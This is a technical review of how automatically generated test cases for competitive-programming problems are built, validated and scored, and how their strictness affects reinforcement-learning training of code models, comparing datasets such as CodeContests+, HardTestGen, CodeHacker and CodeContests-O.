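A low TNR points to weak coverage, but running the same generator more often helps only if it can produce the right kind of input. In ABC139C, the problem about walking along a row of squares, no realistic number of random rows would expose the slow program. A checker that accepts wrong answers also lowers the TNR, and then new inputs may not help.

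Illegal inputs can inflate the TNR, because some wrong programs fail only on them. When *CodeHacker* removed illegal inputs from the CodeContests+ tests for 1,000 problems, the TNR fell from 82.18% to 82.08%. The drop was tiny because CodeContests+ had few illegal inputs left, but it could be much larger in a set that nobody had validated.

### Sending the failures back to the model

*CodeContests-O* describes a loop that tries to repair a problem's tests:

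1. GPT-5 starts from the problem's CodeContests+ generator. It summarises the input constraints, thinks of mistakes that contestants might make, edits the generator if necessary and writes commands for it.
2. Software runs the commands, and the reference solution supplies the expected outputs.
3. The software runs the labelled submissions on these tests. There are on average 309 correct and 594 wrong ones per problem, after the removal of programs that don't compile or that crash on the public tests. The correct programs must also pass those public tests.
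4. The model receives a report on the correct programs that failed and the wrong programs that passed, along with any errors from the generator or the reference solution.
5. The model works out what went wrong, then lists edits to the generator, commands to remove and commands to add. It also revises the checker.

The loop returns to step 2 until the TPR reaches 0.95 and the TNR reaches 0.90, or until three rounds of revisions are complete. To save space, the prompt for each revision replaces the full conversation with the problem statement and the latest generator and commands, presented as if the model had written them on its first attempt.

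In ABC139C, the first commands might produce only random heights. The report would then show that a slow program with two nested loops had passed. The model could use that program's code to identify steadily falling heights as a slow case, add an option for them to the generator and write a command that uses the option. This is easier than guessing in advance which slow programs people will write.

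The stated aim is for every correct program to give the expected output, but the loop accepts a set of tests once 95% do. The finished dataset's average TPR is about 89%, so some problems must have run out of rounds before reaching 95%.

Wrong labels can make the loop remove good tests. In the square-root problem, some submissions labelled correct may use the floating-point function and fail on 10¹⁸ − 1. The model is prompted to replace commands whose inputs make correct solutions fail, so it may remove the one input that exposes the bug.

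If the bug is in the reference solution, the correct programs fail and the model gets the same instruction. The model can change the generator, the commands and the checker, but it cannot replace the reference solution.

### Attacking one submission at a time

The *CodeHacker* system imitates hacking on Codeforces. Before it attacks submitted programs, it tries to break its own validator and checker, a step called calibration.

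In each round, the agent writes an illegal input that the validator should reject and an unusual legal input that it should accept. If either verdict is wrong, the agent rewrites the validator with the failed examples in its prompt. It stops after a set number of consecutive rounds without finding a flaw.

The paper gives two examples of faulty validators from CodeContests+. In Codeforces 309C, memory blocks have sizes 2ᵇ, where b may be zero. The validator required b to be at least 1, so it rejected every input with a block of size 1. A legal probe with b = 0 exposes this error. In Codeforces 177C2, there are up to 2,000 people and at most 100,000 pairs of friends. The validator allowed every possible pair, nearly two million in total, so a correct program could time out on an input that the validator accepted. An illegal probe with 100,001 pairs exposes the error.

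The agent tests the checker with a wrong output that looks plausible and a correct output that differs from the reference output. In Codeforces 25B, a program must split a phone number into groups of two or three digits with hyphens between them. The original checker splits the output at the hyphens and examines each group, but the C++ function it uses ignores an empty last group, so it would accept "12-34-" for the number 1234 despite the extra hyphen at the end.

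A model that writes probes can also get their answers wrong. To reduce this risk for the checker, the agent uses only small inputs and explains its answer step by step, and a second model reviews the result.

The attacks then target wrong submissions that pass the existing tests. The researchers found about 6,000 of these in CodeContests+. An agent called the Code Analyst reads each submission and looks for a weakness. It can run the submission on small inputs, such as two unconnected nodes if it suspects a bug with disconnected graphs. It can also use Python to count a loop's worst-case operations or check whether a value would overflow.

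The system uses this analysis to try up to three kinds of attack. One uses very large inputs or extreme structures, and another has the model write a generator for the particular bug. The third looks for hash collisions. For a typical 32-bit hash, about 75,000 random strings give an even chance that two have the same hash, so a simple search works. Programs that compare strings by hash made up about 0.4% of the targets, and this attack broke all of them.

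An attack succeeds if the validator accepts the input, the reference solution passes and the target fails. Because the reference solution also supplies the expected output, passing doesn't show that its answer is right. It can fail only by crashing, running out of time or memory, or printing something that the checker rejects.

If an attack fails, the agent can revise it. With GPT-5-mini, the agent broke 51.4% of the targets. That fell to 46.6% without revision and to 49.9% without the Code Analyst, so revising attacks helped more than reading the program closely.

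A successful attack on one program may also cause programs labelled correct to fail. Wang and colleagues would normally take this as a sign of a faulty test, but the *CodeHacker* paper interprets it as a bug the judge missed. Faulty tests and missed bugs both occur, and the TPR can't distinguish between them. Someone has to examine how the failing program handles that input, or compare its output with that of a slow but simple solution.

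### Refining tests without labels

*EvolveCoder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also builds tests from the behaviour of programs, but nobody has labelled these programs as right or wrong. Eight language models each write eight solutions to a problem. Software runs all 64 solutions on the tests and records which tests each one passes.

The system then asks a model for new tests in two ways. In the first, it removes tests that nearly every program passes and selects five programs: the two with the highest pass rates and three whose results differ most from one another. The model receives their code and results and tries to write tests that the best programs fail. In the second, the system selects five programs with similar results and asks for tests that at least one of them passes and at least one fails.

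After three rounds, the average number of tests per problem had grown from 10.8 to 35. The system removes tests that fewer than 10% of the programs pass, keeps at most five tests with the same pattern of passes and failures, and drops problems with fewer than five tests left. It also drops a problem if more than 60 of the 64 programs solve it.

The model writes both the input and the expected output of each test, as a single line of Python. The prompt requires it to follow the problem statement rather than copy any program's behaviour. No trusted program checks the answers, and often none could, because GPT-4.1-mini first rewrites each contest problem as a harder question that the old solution may not solve.

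EvolveCoder therefore isn't an example of the method where human solutions supply the answers. Its main protection against wrong answers is the 10% rule, but the rule can fail. If seven or more of the 64 programs misread a problem in the same way as the model that wrote the test, the test stays and the correct programs fail it. The rule also removes a correct test if only six programs handle a difficult case correctly. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee the tests are correct.

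*ACE* (2026), in which one model alternates between writing programs and attacking them, uses a looser filter. It removes a test only if every candidate program fails, because such tests tend to have invalid inputs. This too can remove a valid input that is too hard for all the candidates.

Without labels, TPR and TNR can't be calculated. A falling pass rate could mean that the tests have become stricter or that more of their expected outputs are wrong, and Ruan and colleagues caution that it doesn't prove the tests are better. On ordinary contest problems, their way of choosing programs could be combined with a reference solution that computes the outputs, which would avoid most of the wrong ones.

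### Choosing the wrong programs

An engineer can get wrong programs from people, from models or by mutating a correct program. Human submissions are plentiful and come with verdicts. Programs written by the policy, or a similar model, are closer to what the tests will grade, but someone has to determine which are wrong. Mutants are easy to make, although some are still correct.

Tests that catch one kind of mistake can miss another. In ABC139C, the falling heights catch the slow program but miss a mutant that wrongly stops at a square of equal height, while a short row with a tie does the reverse. An engineer who tested the inputs only against mutants like this one could get a TNR of 100% without any large inputs.

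Human submissions have their own bias, because many contestants make the same easy mistakes. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, argue that these repeated mistakes inflate the scores of mediocre tests. They represent each wrong program as a row of ones and zeros, with a 1 for every official test that it fails. A made-up set of 100 wrong programs might look like this:

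| Wrong programs | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last row is the sum of the other two, so the table has only two independent patterns. The number of independent patterns is the rank of the matrix, and it is also the most official tests needed to catch every program. Here two tests are enough, for example tests 1 and 3.

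Luo and colleagues keep as many programs as the rank and choose them to overlap as little as possible. They measure the overlap of two programs by dividing the number of tests that both fail by the number that at least one fails. The first two rows have an overlap of 0, and each has an overlap of 2/4 with the last row, so they select one program from each of the first two groups. Finding the best selection is very slow for large tables, so their algorithm, WrongSelect, starts with a random valid selection and swaps programs as long as the overlap falls. It repeats this from many starting points.

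Suppose a new test set detects only the mistake behind the first row, and the last four programs contain both mistakes. The test set catches 94 of the 100 programs but only one of the two that WrongSelect keeps, so its score drops from 94% to 50%.

The finished benchmark has 9,347 wrong programs for 877 problems, less than 2% of the original submissions. Even the best combination of model and test-writing method caught only about 60% of them. This figure doesn't estimate the TNR on ordinary submissions, because the selection removes common mistakes and programs that fail more than 80% of the official tests. The benchmark also includes only C++ programs with the verdict "wrong answer", so it leaves out programs that are too slow or crash.

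A varied collection like this is good for finding gaps in the tests. To estimate how many undeserved rewards the policy will get, an engineer needs a sample of the policy's own wrong programs, in which each kind of mistake appears about as often as the policy makes it.

That sample gets out of date as the policy learns. Training removes the mistakes that the tests catch, so the mistakes they miss become a larger share of those that remain. *Code-A1* (2026) addresses this by training a second model to write tests during the same run and rewarding it more when the current programs fail them. For a fixed set of tests, engineers could instead label some of the policy's programs as right or wrong at intervals and look for mistakes that have started to pass the tests.

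### How many programs are enough

A set of tests that catches all ten of a problem's wrong programs has a measured TNR of 100%, but it could still miss many other wrong programs.

If the true miss rate is m and the programs are independent, the chance of catching all n is (1 − m)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of m at which this chance falls to 5%:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Wrong programs, all caught | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
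|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

With ten programs, the tests might therefore let through a quarter of all wrong programs. For larger samples, 3/n is a good approximation.

The same calculation applies to correct programs. Luo and colleagues use eight correct submissions per problem, and if all eight pass, the tests could still reject up to 31% of correct programs.

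These bounds assume that the programs are independent, but submissions often aren't. A contestant may send nearly the same program five times while trying to fix one bug. If 100 submissions come from ten people who each sent ten near-copies, they provide little more evidence than ten programs would, and the bound is again close to 26%. The bound also applies only to programs like those in the sample. Even if the tests catch all 100 human programs, more than 3% of the policy's wrong programs could still get through.

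Small samples also make a threshold unreliable. With ten wrong programs, a test set whose true miss rate is 20% has a 38% chance of catching at least nine and so reaching a TNR of 0.9. With 100 wrong programs, that chance is below 1%. Wang and colleagues accept problems with as few as ten programs of each kind, so their high-quality label is much stronger evidence for some problems than for others. An engineer could apply the threshold to the rate's lower bound instead of the measured rate, but this would remove many problems with few submissions.

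### Keeping some programs aside

Choosing problems by their measured TNR makes their tests look better than they are. Suppose 1,000 problems all have tests that miss 20% of wrong programs, and each problem's TNR is measured on ten wrong programs. By luck, about 376 problems will have a measured TNR of at least 90%. Their average measured TNR will be about 93%, but on a new sample of wrong programs it would be about 80%, the true rate.

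Repairing tests biases the score further, because the model writes new inputs for the same programs that determine it. An input that exploits one program's array size raises the TNR even if it catches no other program. *CodeContests-O* describes taking feedback and final scores from the same pools of submissions, so its scores don't measure how well the tests work on programs not used for feedback. The definitions in *CodeHacker* also take the attack targets and the programs for the final TNR from the same dataset, so tests that break only the targets still raise the score.

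Dividing the submissions into two parts before the first round solves this. The model sees failures from only one part, and the engineer uses the other once, to measure the finished tests. All submissions by the same person should go into the same part, or near-copies of a program will end up in both. The reference solution shouldn't count among the correct programs, because it almost always passes its own tests. In a sample of ten correct programs, including it could raise a TPR of zero to 10%.

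For training, the most useful programs to hold back are ones the policy wrote, with verdicts from a real judge or careful human review. A few hundred across many problems won't give a reliable rate for any single problem, but they can show whether the dataset as a whole rewards the wrong programs that this policy tends to write.

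## How much stricter the tests are, and what that did for trained models

HardTestGen doesn't use labelled programs to revise its tests, so He and colleagues could score the tests on programs that had played no part in building them. They chose 653 AtCoder and 600 Codeforces problems, and three models each wrote ten programs per problem. The true verdicts came from old official tests for AtCoder and from the judge itself for Codeforces. A separate comparison used ten human submissions, all in Python, for each of 800 Codeforces problems. The table gives average precision, then average recall (TPR), in percent:

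| Author of the programs | TACO | CodeContests | HardTestGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.0 / 79.0 | 51.6 / 86.0 | 79.2 / 91.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 70.2 / 78.9 | 61.8 / 89.6 | 81.5 / 95.4 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 / 75.4 | 84.7 / 89.0 | 93.2 / 96.5 |
| Humans | 81.5 / 80.8 | 77.9 / 86.3 | 79.1 / 93.0 |

HardTestGen leads on both measures for all three models. Its precision exceeds TACO's by 18 points for the weakest model and by about 5 for GPT-4o. He and colleagues attribute this to slow programs, which weaker programmers write more often. Of the models' wrong programs, 30.0% exceed the time limit, compared with 14.9% of the human ones, and TACO's small inputs seldom catch this fault.

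The averages give four difficulty levels equal weight, and the gap is widest at the hardest level, where precision for the 7B model is 55.9% with HardTestGen, 17.8% with TACO and 10.8% with CodeContests. These figures may rest on only 20 correct programs, which would fit the recalls of 95%, 90% and 100%. In that case, HardTestGen would have passed 19 correct programs and 15 wrong ones, and TACO 18 correct and about 83 wrong. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, but HardTestGen's precision could easily differ by ten points in another sample.

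The Codeforces programs are also not a random sample. For problems on which the three test sets disagreed, He and colleagues sent the judge 50% of the programs, but only 5% for problems on which the sets agreed. If the sets disagreed on a tenth of the problems, those problems would supply more than half of the judged programs. Unless they reweighted the results, this makes the test sets look more different than they would on a random sample. The AtCoder half avoids this bias, but CodeContests has almost no AtCoder problems, so He and colleagues reconstructed the AlphaCode method to make its tests there.

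On human submissions, TACO has slightly higher precision than HardTestGen and much lower recall. These averages imply that, for every 100 correct programs, TACO's tests pass about 81 correct and 18 wrong programs, while HardTestGen's pass 93 correct and 25 wrong. TACO is therefore a little stricter with wrong programs, but it fails nearly three times as many correct ones. For training, the rows for model-written programs matter more, because the policy is a model.

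At the second-hardest level, a quarter of the 7B model's correct programs fail HardTestGen's tests. The cause is probably illegal short inputs, wrong expected outputs or faulty checkers, rather than the large inputs. Recall at this level is already down to 76% with only the short inputs that GPT-4o wrote directly, and adding all the others lowers it by less than a point.

### What each kind of input contributes

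He and colleagues also graded the same programs with parts of their test sets. They started with the direct inputs, added the random or stratified ones, and finally added the hacking inputs. Average precision rose at each step:

| Author of the programs | Direct only | Plus random or stratified | Plus hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 42.4% | 64.7% | 79.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 53.1% | 73.2% | 81.5% |
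| GPT-4o | 80.9% | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| Humans | 62.7% | 76.8% | 79.1% |

The random and stratified inputs produce a larger gain than the hacking inputs in every row. But the comparison favours them because they are added first, so the hacking inputs get credit only for catching wrong programs that the others missed.

For the 7B model, most of the gain from hacking inputs comes from the second-easiest difficulty level, where precision rises from 53% to 95%. At the same level, precision rises from 67% to 91% for the 14B model and hardly changes for GPT-4o. A few problems like ABC139C could produce this pattern. If a weak model writes the same slow program in most of its ten attempts, one input with steadily falling heights makes all of those attempts fail.

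He and colleagues say that recall always drops by less than 1%. That is true of the averages when the hacking inputs are added. But measured from the direct inputs alone, average recall for the 14B model falls by 1.9 points, from 97.2% to 95.4%. This loss is still small compared with the 28-point gain in precision.

### Why the same tests do worse on hard problems

A formula shows how precision falls as problems get harder. If p is the share of graded programs that are correct, then

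precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − TNR)).

Suppose TPR and TNR are both 90%, and the policy writes 1,000 programs. If half are correct, 450 correct programs and 50 wrong ones pass, so precision is 90%. If only 5% are correct, 45 correct programs and 95 wrong ones pass, and precision is 32%.

Stricter tests therefore help most on problems that the policy can rarely solve. With TPR still at 90%, precision would be:

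| TNR | Half of the programs correct | 5% of the programs correct |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82% | 19% |
| 90% | 90% | 32% |
| 95% | 95% | 49% |
| 99% | 99% | 83% |

Common training algorithms make this worse because they grade each program relative to a group of programs written for the same problem. DAPO, which Wang and colleagues use, subtracts the group's average reward from the program's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training pushes the policy towards or away from that program. GRPO, which He and colleagues use, normally does the same. Because of the division, rewards of 1 and 0 give the same advantages as rewards of +1 and −1.

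In a group of 16 programs of which k pass, each passing program has an advantage of √((16 − k)/k). This is 1 if eight programs pass and √15, or about 3.9, if only one does, so a lone passing program counts nearly four times as much as each of the eight. That weighting makes sense if the program is correct, but on a hard problem the only one that passes may well be wrong.

If all 16 programs are wrong and fail, their rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from the group. If a wrong program passes, the policy learns from a mistake as if it were correct. The chance that at least one of 16 independent wrong programs passes is 81% with a TNR of 90% (1 − 0.9¹⁶) and 15% with a TNR of 99%. A false negative usually does less harm on such a problem, because if the only correct program fails along with the others, the policy misses a chance to learn but isn't pushed in a wrong direction.

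### Why scores from different papers don't match

Three other evaluations used TPR and TNR, which depend less on the mix of programs. Zhou and colleagues graded 195,988 human submissions to 7,538 problems, half of them correct. *CodeContests-O* used about 11 million submissions, and *CodeHacker* covered 2,000 problems, half of which need a custom checker. All three scored several of the same test sets. The table gives TPR, then TNR, in percent:

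| Test set | Zhou and colleagues | *CodeContests-O* | *CodeHacker*, standard checking | *CodeHacker*, custom checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 53.7 / 92.3 | 85.2 / 81.5 | 99.0 / 76.3 | 84.7 / 77.7 |
| TACO | 73.1 / 88.5 | not scored | 96.5 / 83.7 | 82.7 / 85.5 |
| HardTestGen | 74.2 / 87.9 | 68.1 / 89.2 | 98.3 / 79.3 | 86.6 / 75.4 |
| CodeContests+ | 68.4 / 91.4 | 83.8 / 89.4 | 96.0 / 85.7 | 96.6 / 84.0 |
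| The team's own tests | 85.9 / 96.3 | 89.4 / 90.9 | 95.9 / 96.3 | 96.4 / 96.1 |

The rates are comparable only within a column. The TPR of CodeContests ranges from 54% to 99%, mainly because the teams prepared the tests and programs differently. *CodeHacker* first removed illegal inputs from every test set and, for problems with several right answers, replaced the checkers with its own, which repaired the main faults of the older sets before scoring them. *CodeContests-O* excluded programs that were labelled correct but failed the public tests, and these are the programs most likely to fail other tests too.

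Even the ranking of the test sets differs between evaluations. HardTestGen has a higher TPR than CodeContests+ in the evaluation by Zhou and colleagues, but its TPR is almost 16 points lower than that of CodeContests+ in *CodeContests-O*. *CodeContests-O* suggests that HardTestGen's focus on edge cases makes its tests reject valid solutions. The ablation by He and colleagues makes this unlikely, since adding the hacking inputs lowered average recall by less than one point. A mismatch between HardTestGen's checkers and the software that ran them could also produce such a low TPR.

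In the first column, CodeContests has a higher TNR than HardTestGen (92.3% against 87.9%), but its tests also fail 46% of the correct programs, so much of their apparent strictness is probably spurious. *CodeHacker* removed the illegal inputs and measured a TNR of only 76% to 78% for CodeContests.

That cleaning step also provides a second estimate of how many inputs are legal. *CodeHacker*'s validators accepted 71.4% of the inputs in CodeContests, close to the 67.1% that Wang and colleagues found with theirs. The *CodeHacker* validators also accepted 81.8% in TACO, 97.3% in HardTestGen and 99.7% in CodeContests+, so writing generators and validators seems to have removed most of the illegal inputs.

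Wang and colleagues compared CodeContests+ with the original CodeContests by counting how many of 10,166 problems were usable, meaning they had a TPR and TNR of at least 0.9. CodeContests+ has almost twice as many usable problems, with about 98 tests per problem compared with about 101 in CodeContests. With only 25 tests per problem, it still has over 80% more usable problems than CodeContests. Most of the improvement therefore came from better tests and checkers, and quadrupling the number of tests added little.

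When a solution must pass every test to be accepted, adding tests can only lower the TPR and raise the TNR. *CodeContests-O* shows this for CodeContests+, where going from 25 tests to about 97 raised the TNR from 86.0% to 89.4% and lowered the TPR from 85.7% to 83.8%.

#### Small differences and large claims

Zhou and colleagues report that AutoCode's tests agree with official verdicts nearly 99% of the time, compared with less than 81% for HardTestGen, but these figures come from different experiments. On the 7,538 problems where both methods were tested, agreement was 91.1% for AutoCode, with tests written by OpenAI's o3, and 81.0% for HardTestGen. AutoCode reached 98.7% on 720 recent Codeforces problems, with tests written by GPT-5 and graded on model-written programs. Zhou and colleagues could not run the older methods on those problems because the methods' code was unavailable.

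On the 720 problems, 1.3% of wrong programs passed the tests and 1.2% of correct ones failed. At these rates, if 5% of a policy's programs were correct, 80% of those that passed would be correct. All 33 programs received the official verdict on 85.6% of the problems, while about 20 problems had four or more errors each. Dropping those 20 or so problems would remove a large share of the bad rewards, if a developer could identify them.

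The published version of *CodeContests-O* gives a TPR of 89.35% and a TNR of 90.30%. An earlier version gives 89.37% and 90.89% after three rounds of revision, and its figures after two rounds match the published ones. The first round raised TPR from 86.0% to 89.2%, which was nearly all of the improvement. TNR rose by only 1.5 points over all three rounds.

The abstract of *CodeContests-O* claims improvements of 4.30% and 8.78% over CodeContests and CodeContests+, but the detailed results show that these figures mix two comparisons. The 4.30% is the gain in TPR over the version of CodeContests+ with about 62 tests per problem, and the 8.78% is the gain in TNR over the original CodeContests. Compared with the version of CodeContests+ with about 97 tests per problem, the published TPR of CodeContests-O is 5.5 points higher and its TNR is 1.0 point higher.

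The increase in *CodeHacker* is larger. On problems with custom checkers, adding the attack inputs raised the TNR from 84.0% to 96.1%, while the TPR fell from 96.6% to 96.4%. If 5% of the programs were correct, precision would rise from 24% to 56%. The added inputs caught about three-quarters of the wrong programs that had passed the earlier tests, although GPT-5-mini broke only about half of the programs it attacked. An input written to break one program probably often breaks others with the same bug. As with *CodeContests-O*, the gain may be smaller on programs that weren't used to build the tests.

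The stricter tests lower strong models' scores only slightly. DeepSeek V3.2's measured success rate fell from 83.3% to 81.6%, so the new tests rejected about 2% of the programs that had passed. Qwen3-32B without its reasoning mode fell from 51.0% to 47.5%, a rejection of about 7%. This fits the base-rate calculation, since a weaker model writes more wrong programs that the old tests could miss.

Klear-CodeTest's quality scores don't belong in the table, because its definition of a correct program guarantees a TPR of 100% for every test set it compares.

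### Training with the same problems and different tests

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B twice on the same roughly 5,000 problems with identical settings, once with TACO's tests and once with their own. The tests were the only intended difference. They evaluated the models on 105 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark built from recent contest problems. To prevent overlap, they removed LiveCodeBench's problems from the HardTestGen dataset.

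They measured pass@1, the average chance that a single attempt solves a problem, and pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts does:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before this training | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Trained with TACO's tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| Trained with HardTestGen's tests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

The pass@1 figures are weak evidence. If each model made ten attempts per problem, the model trained with HardTestGen's tests wrote about 10 more correct programs out of 1,050 than the untrained model. The gap between it and the TACO run is about 26 programs. Repeating the training with another random seed could plausibly change the result by that much, and the comparison has no error bars.

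The gain in pass@10 is more promising. The percentages correspond to 59, 60 and 68 solved problems, so the HardTestGen run solved eight more than the TACO run. The strength of this evidence depends on which problems each model solved. If the HardTestGen model solved all 60 that the TACO model did and eight more, a split that uneven would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. If it solved 14 that the TACO model missed but missed 6 that the TACO model solved, the probability would be about 12%. Neither calculation accounts for differences between training runs.

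For each run, He and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the highest validation reward in the first 100 steps. They also take HardTestGen's generally higher reward curve as evidence of better rewards. The higher curve may not show this, because the tests themselves affect the reward. If each run's own tests graded its validation programs, TACO's curve would be lower simply because its tests fail more correct programs.

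#### Training on programs that passed

In rejection sampling, a model writes several answers, and developers fine-tune it on the ones that pass. He and colleagues sampled five answers from Qwen3-4B per problem and selected 4,989 problems with at least one pass and one failure under HardTestGen's tests. They then fine-tuned the model on one answer per problem, chosen in three ways:

| Answers used for fine-tuning | pass@1 | pass@10 |
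|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Failed the tests | 34.0% | 54.9% |
| Chosen at random | 32.8% | 57.1% |
| Passed the tests | 36.0% | 60.0% |

All three versions lowered pass@1, including the one that used only passing answers. That version did best of the three on both measures, as expected if the tests are useful. But the random answers gave a lower pass@1 than the failed ones, even though some of the random answers must have passed. Unless failed programs are better training data than a random mix, this 1.25-point difference is probably noise, and it is larger than the 0.9-point gain in pass@1 from reinforcement learning.

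The fine-tuning experiment also can't show how much HardTestGen improves on weaker tests. To measure that, He and colleagues would have had to fine-tune on a fourth set of answers, chosen with TACO's tests.

### Training on CodeContests and its successors

Wang and colleagues trained a much larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, after first fine-tuning it on examples of reasoning. They report the average success rate over 15 attempts at LiveCodeBench problems from August 2024 to February 2025:

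| Tests used in training | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 0.958 | 0.786 | 0.329 |
| CodeContests+ | 0.965 | 0.812 | 0.340 |

The 2.6-point gain on medium problems removes about an eighth of the failures, while the gain on hard problems is only 1.1 points. Fifteen attempts per problem reduce the luck in individual answers, but they can't show how much the results would change with a second training run, and the results again have no error bars. All three differences are in the same direction.

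It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the tests, because the paper describes the experiment in two ways. According to one passage, both runs used the same problems. According to another, the experiment compared the high-quality subset of CodeContests+ with the original CodeContests. If the second description is right, the new run would also have benefited from the removal of bad problems, while the old run would have kept thousands of problems on which even correct programs almost never pass. A developer could remove those by filtering the old dataset, without writing new tests.

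*CodeContests-O* reports the largest gains. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on worked solutions to Codeforces problems, then applied GRPO with different datasets under the same settings. These are the resulting pass@1 scores on LiveCodeBench, in percent:

| Tests used in training | All | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 25.1 | 58.9 | 13.3 | 0.6 |
| CodeContests | 27.1 | 64.7 | 13.6 | 0.8 |
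| HardTestGen | 26.5 | 62.6 | 14.1 | 0.5 |
| CodeContests+, 25 tests per problem | 26.5 | 65.1 | 12.2 | 0.1 |
| CodeContests+, 62 tests | 29.2 | 67.5 | 16.4 | 0.8 |
| CodeContests+, 97 tests | 29.6 | 64.4 | 19.9 | 1.2 |
| CodeContests-O, 40 tests | 34.6 | 70.4 | 26.6 | 2.5 |

The 9.5-point improvement reported in the abstract is the gain over the starting model, so it includes any gain that reinforcement learning would have produced with any reasonable tests. The gain over training on CodeContests is 7.5 points, and the gain over training on the best version of CodeContests+ is 5.0.

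Most of these runs also used different problems. CodeContests has 13,610 problems and HardTestGen about 26,600, so a model trained for the same number of steps trains on a different selection from each. The comparison between CodeContests+ and CodeContests-O is fairer, because they have 11,690 and 11,682 problems drawn from the same source.

The cleanest comparison is between the three versions of CodeContests+, which have the same problems, generators and checkers. Going from 25 tests to 97 raised pass@1 from 26.5% to 29.6%, even though the larger set fails slightly more correct programs. This suggests that, at these error rates, catching more wrong programs helped more than rejecting a few more correct ones hurt, as one would expect for a weak policy, most of whose programs are wrong.

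The other rows fit less well. CodeContests+ with 25 tests has a higher TPR and TNR than CodeContests in the same paper, yet it produced a slightly worse model. HardTestGen has a TPR of only 68% there, yet it produced a model as good as the one from that version of CodeContests+. Either differences of a point or two are noise, or the average rates leave out something that matters in training, such as whether the errors fall on problems the policy can learn from.

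The starting model rarely solved hard problems, which also helps to explain why scores on them barely improved. If the training problems were as difficult for it as those in LiveCodeBench, a TPR of 89.4% and a TNR of 90.9% would give a precision of 93% on easy problems, 60% on medium ones and 6% on hard ones. On hard problems, about 16 wrong programs would earn a reward for each correct one. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, without any of this training, solved 2.7% of the hard problems, slightly more than the best of the trained models.

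*CodeHacker* trained Qwen3-4B with DAPO and tested it on 287 AtCoder problems from LiveCodeBench. The model trained with the added attack inputs had the highest pass@5 at every difficulty level. These inputs greatly raise the TNR and hardly change the TPR, so comparing them with the unmodified tests on the same problems would nearly isolate the effect of strictness.

If a policy trained on EvolveCoder's data performed better, it would be much harder to attribute the improvement to the stricter tests, because the questions were rewritten too. Developers could separate the two effects by training a second policy on the same rewritten questions with the tests from before the first round of refinement.

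## When the reference solution is wrong or peculiar

*LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review of the field, states two assumptions behind tests that take their answers from a reference solution. The reference must do what the problem requires, and the test must ignore the reference's incidental behaviour. A bug in the reference violates the first assumption. Even with a correct reference, a test violates the second if it demands the same rounding, spacing or choice among several right answers.

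### Bugs that the judge never triggered

Suppose a problem gives a list of integers and asks for the largest sum of any non-empty run of consecutive numbers. For 4, −1, 3 the answer is 6. The usual program keeps track of the best sum so far. If it mistakenly starts that value at 0, it prints 0 for −5, −2, −9, although the right answer is −2.

A judge whose tests all contain a positive number accepts this program. Random tests are unlikely to expose it, because a list of 20 numbers with random signs is all negative about one time in a million. But a model that writes short inputs directly could easily produce −5, −2, −9, and the accepted program would supply 0 as the expected output.

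Every successful hack on Codeforces exposes a bug in a program that had passed the site's tests up to then. *CodeHacker* describes Codehacks, Max Hort and Leon Moonen's dataset of past hacks. The site's public interface did not provide the broken programs, so they matched hacks to programs afterwards by looking for failures.

*CodeHacker* also gives a rough idea of how common such bugs are. When it added its attack inputs to the CodeContests+ tests, another 0.16% of the programs labelled correct failed on ordinary problems, and another 0.24% on problems with custom checkers. Some of these failures may come from faulty references instead. The published averages don't show whether many accepted programs failed on the same problem, as expected with a faulty reference, or the failures were spread over many problems, as expected with separate bugs.

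Official tests and public datasets also contain errors. Wang and colleagues mention one in the official tests at the 2007 ICPC world finals, and in HardTestGen, 6.62% of the problems had only erroneous reference programs. In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran TACO's solutions on its own tests. Of the 7,918 problems with at least 50 tests and at least one submitted solution, 1,600 (20%) had no solution that passed every test. This figure shows how often the dataset's programs and tests contradict each other, but not every contradiction is a bug, because some of these problems can't be judged by comparing a program's output with a stored one.

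### Correct references with awkward habits

Correct programs can disagree on inputs that the problem statement rules out. Suppose the task is to check whether a list contains a given number, and the statement guarantees that the list is sorted. One correct program reads the whole list, while another uses binary search, which looks at the middle number and then discards half of the list. If a faulty generator produces the list 5, 1, 3 and the target 5, the first program finds it, but the binary search looks at 1, discards everything to its left and reports that 5 is missing. A test that uses either program's output as the expected answer will fail the other program, even though both are correct.

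A Python reference can calculate with numbers far above the stated limit because Python's integers grow as needed, but a correct C++ program may overflow on them, as in the multiplication problem with the missing check on m. The TACO programs, which He and colleagues list as Python, are the only references for eight of the 13 sites in their dataset. The programs the team used to tune its model were all in C++.

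A C++ reference solution that reads past the end of an array may print whatever is in memory, and its output can change with the compiler. Fu and colleagues found that C and C++ solutions to CodeContests problems produced a lower share of valid tests than Python solutions did. They don't explain the difference, and such undefined behaviour is only one possible cause.

Ties can also produce peculiar outputs. If the problem about stretches also asks where the best stretch begins and ends, the list 3, −3, 3 has three right answers: the first number, the last number or the whole list. A program that replaces its best stretch only when it finds a larger sum keeps the first number. One that also replaces it on a tie ends up with a later answer. Unless a checker accepts all three answers, a correct program can fail because it uses "greater than" where the reference solution uses "greater than or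 equal to", or the reverse.

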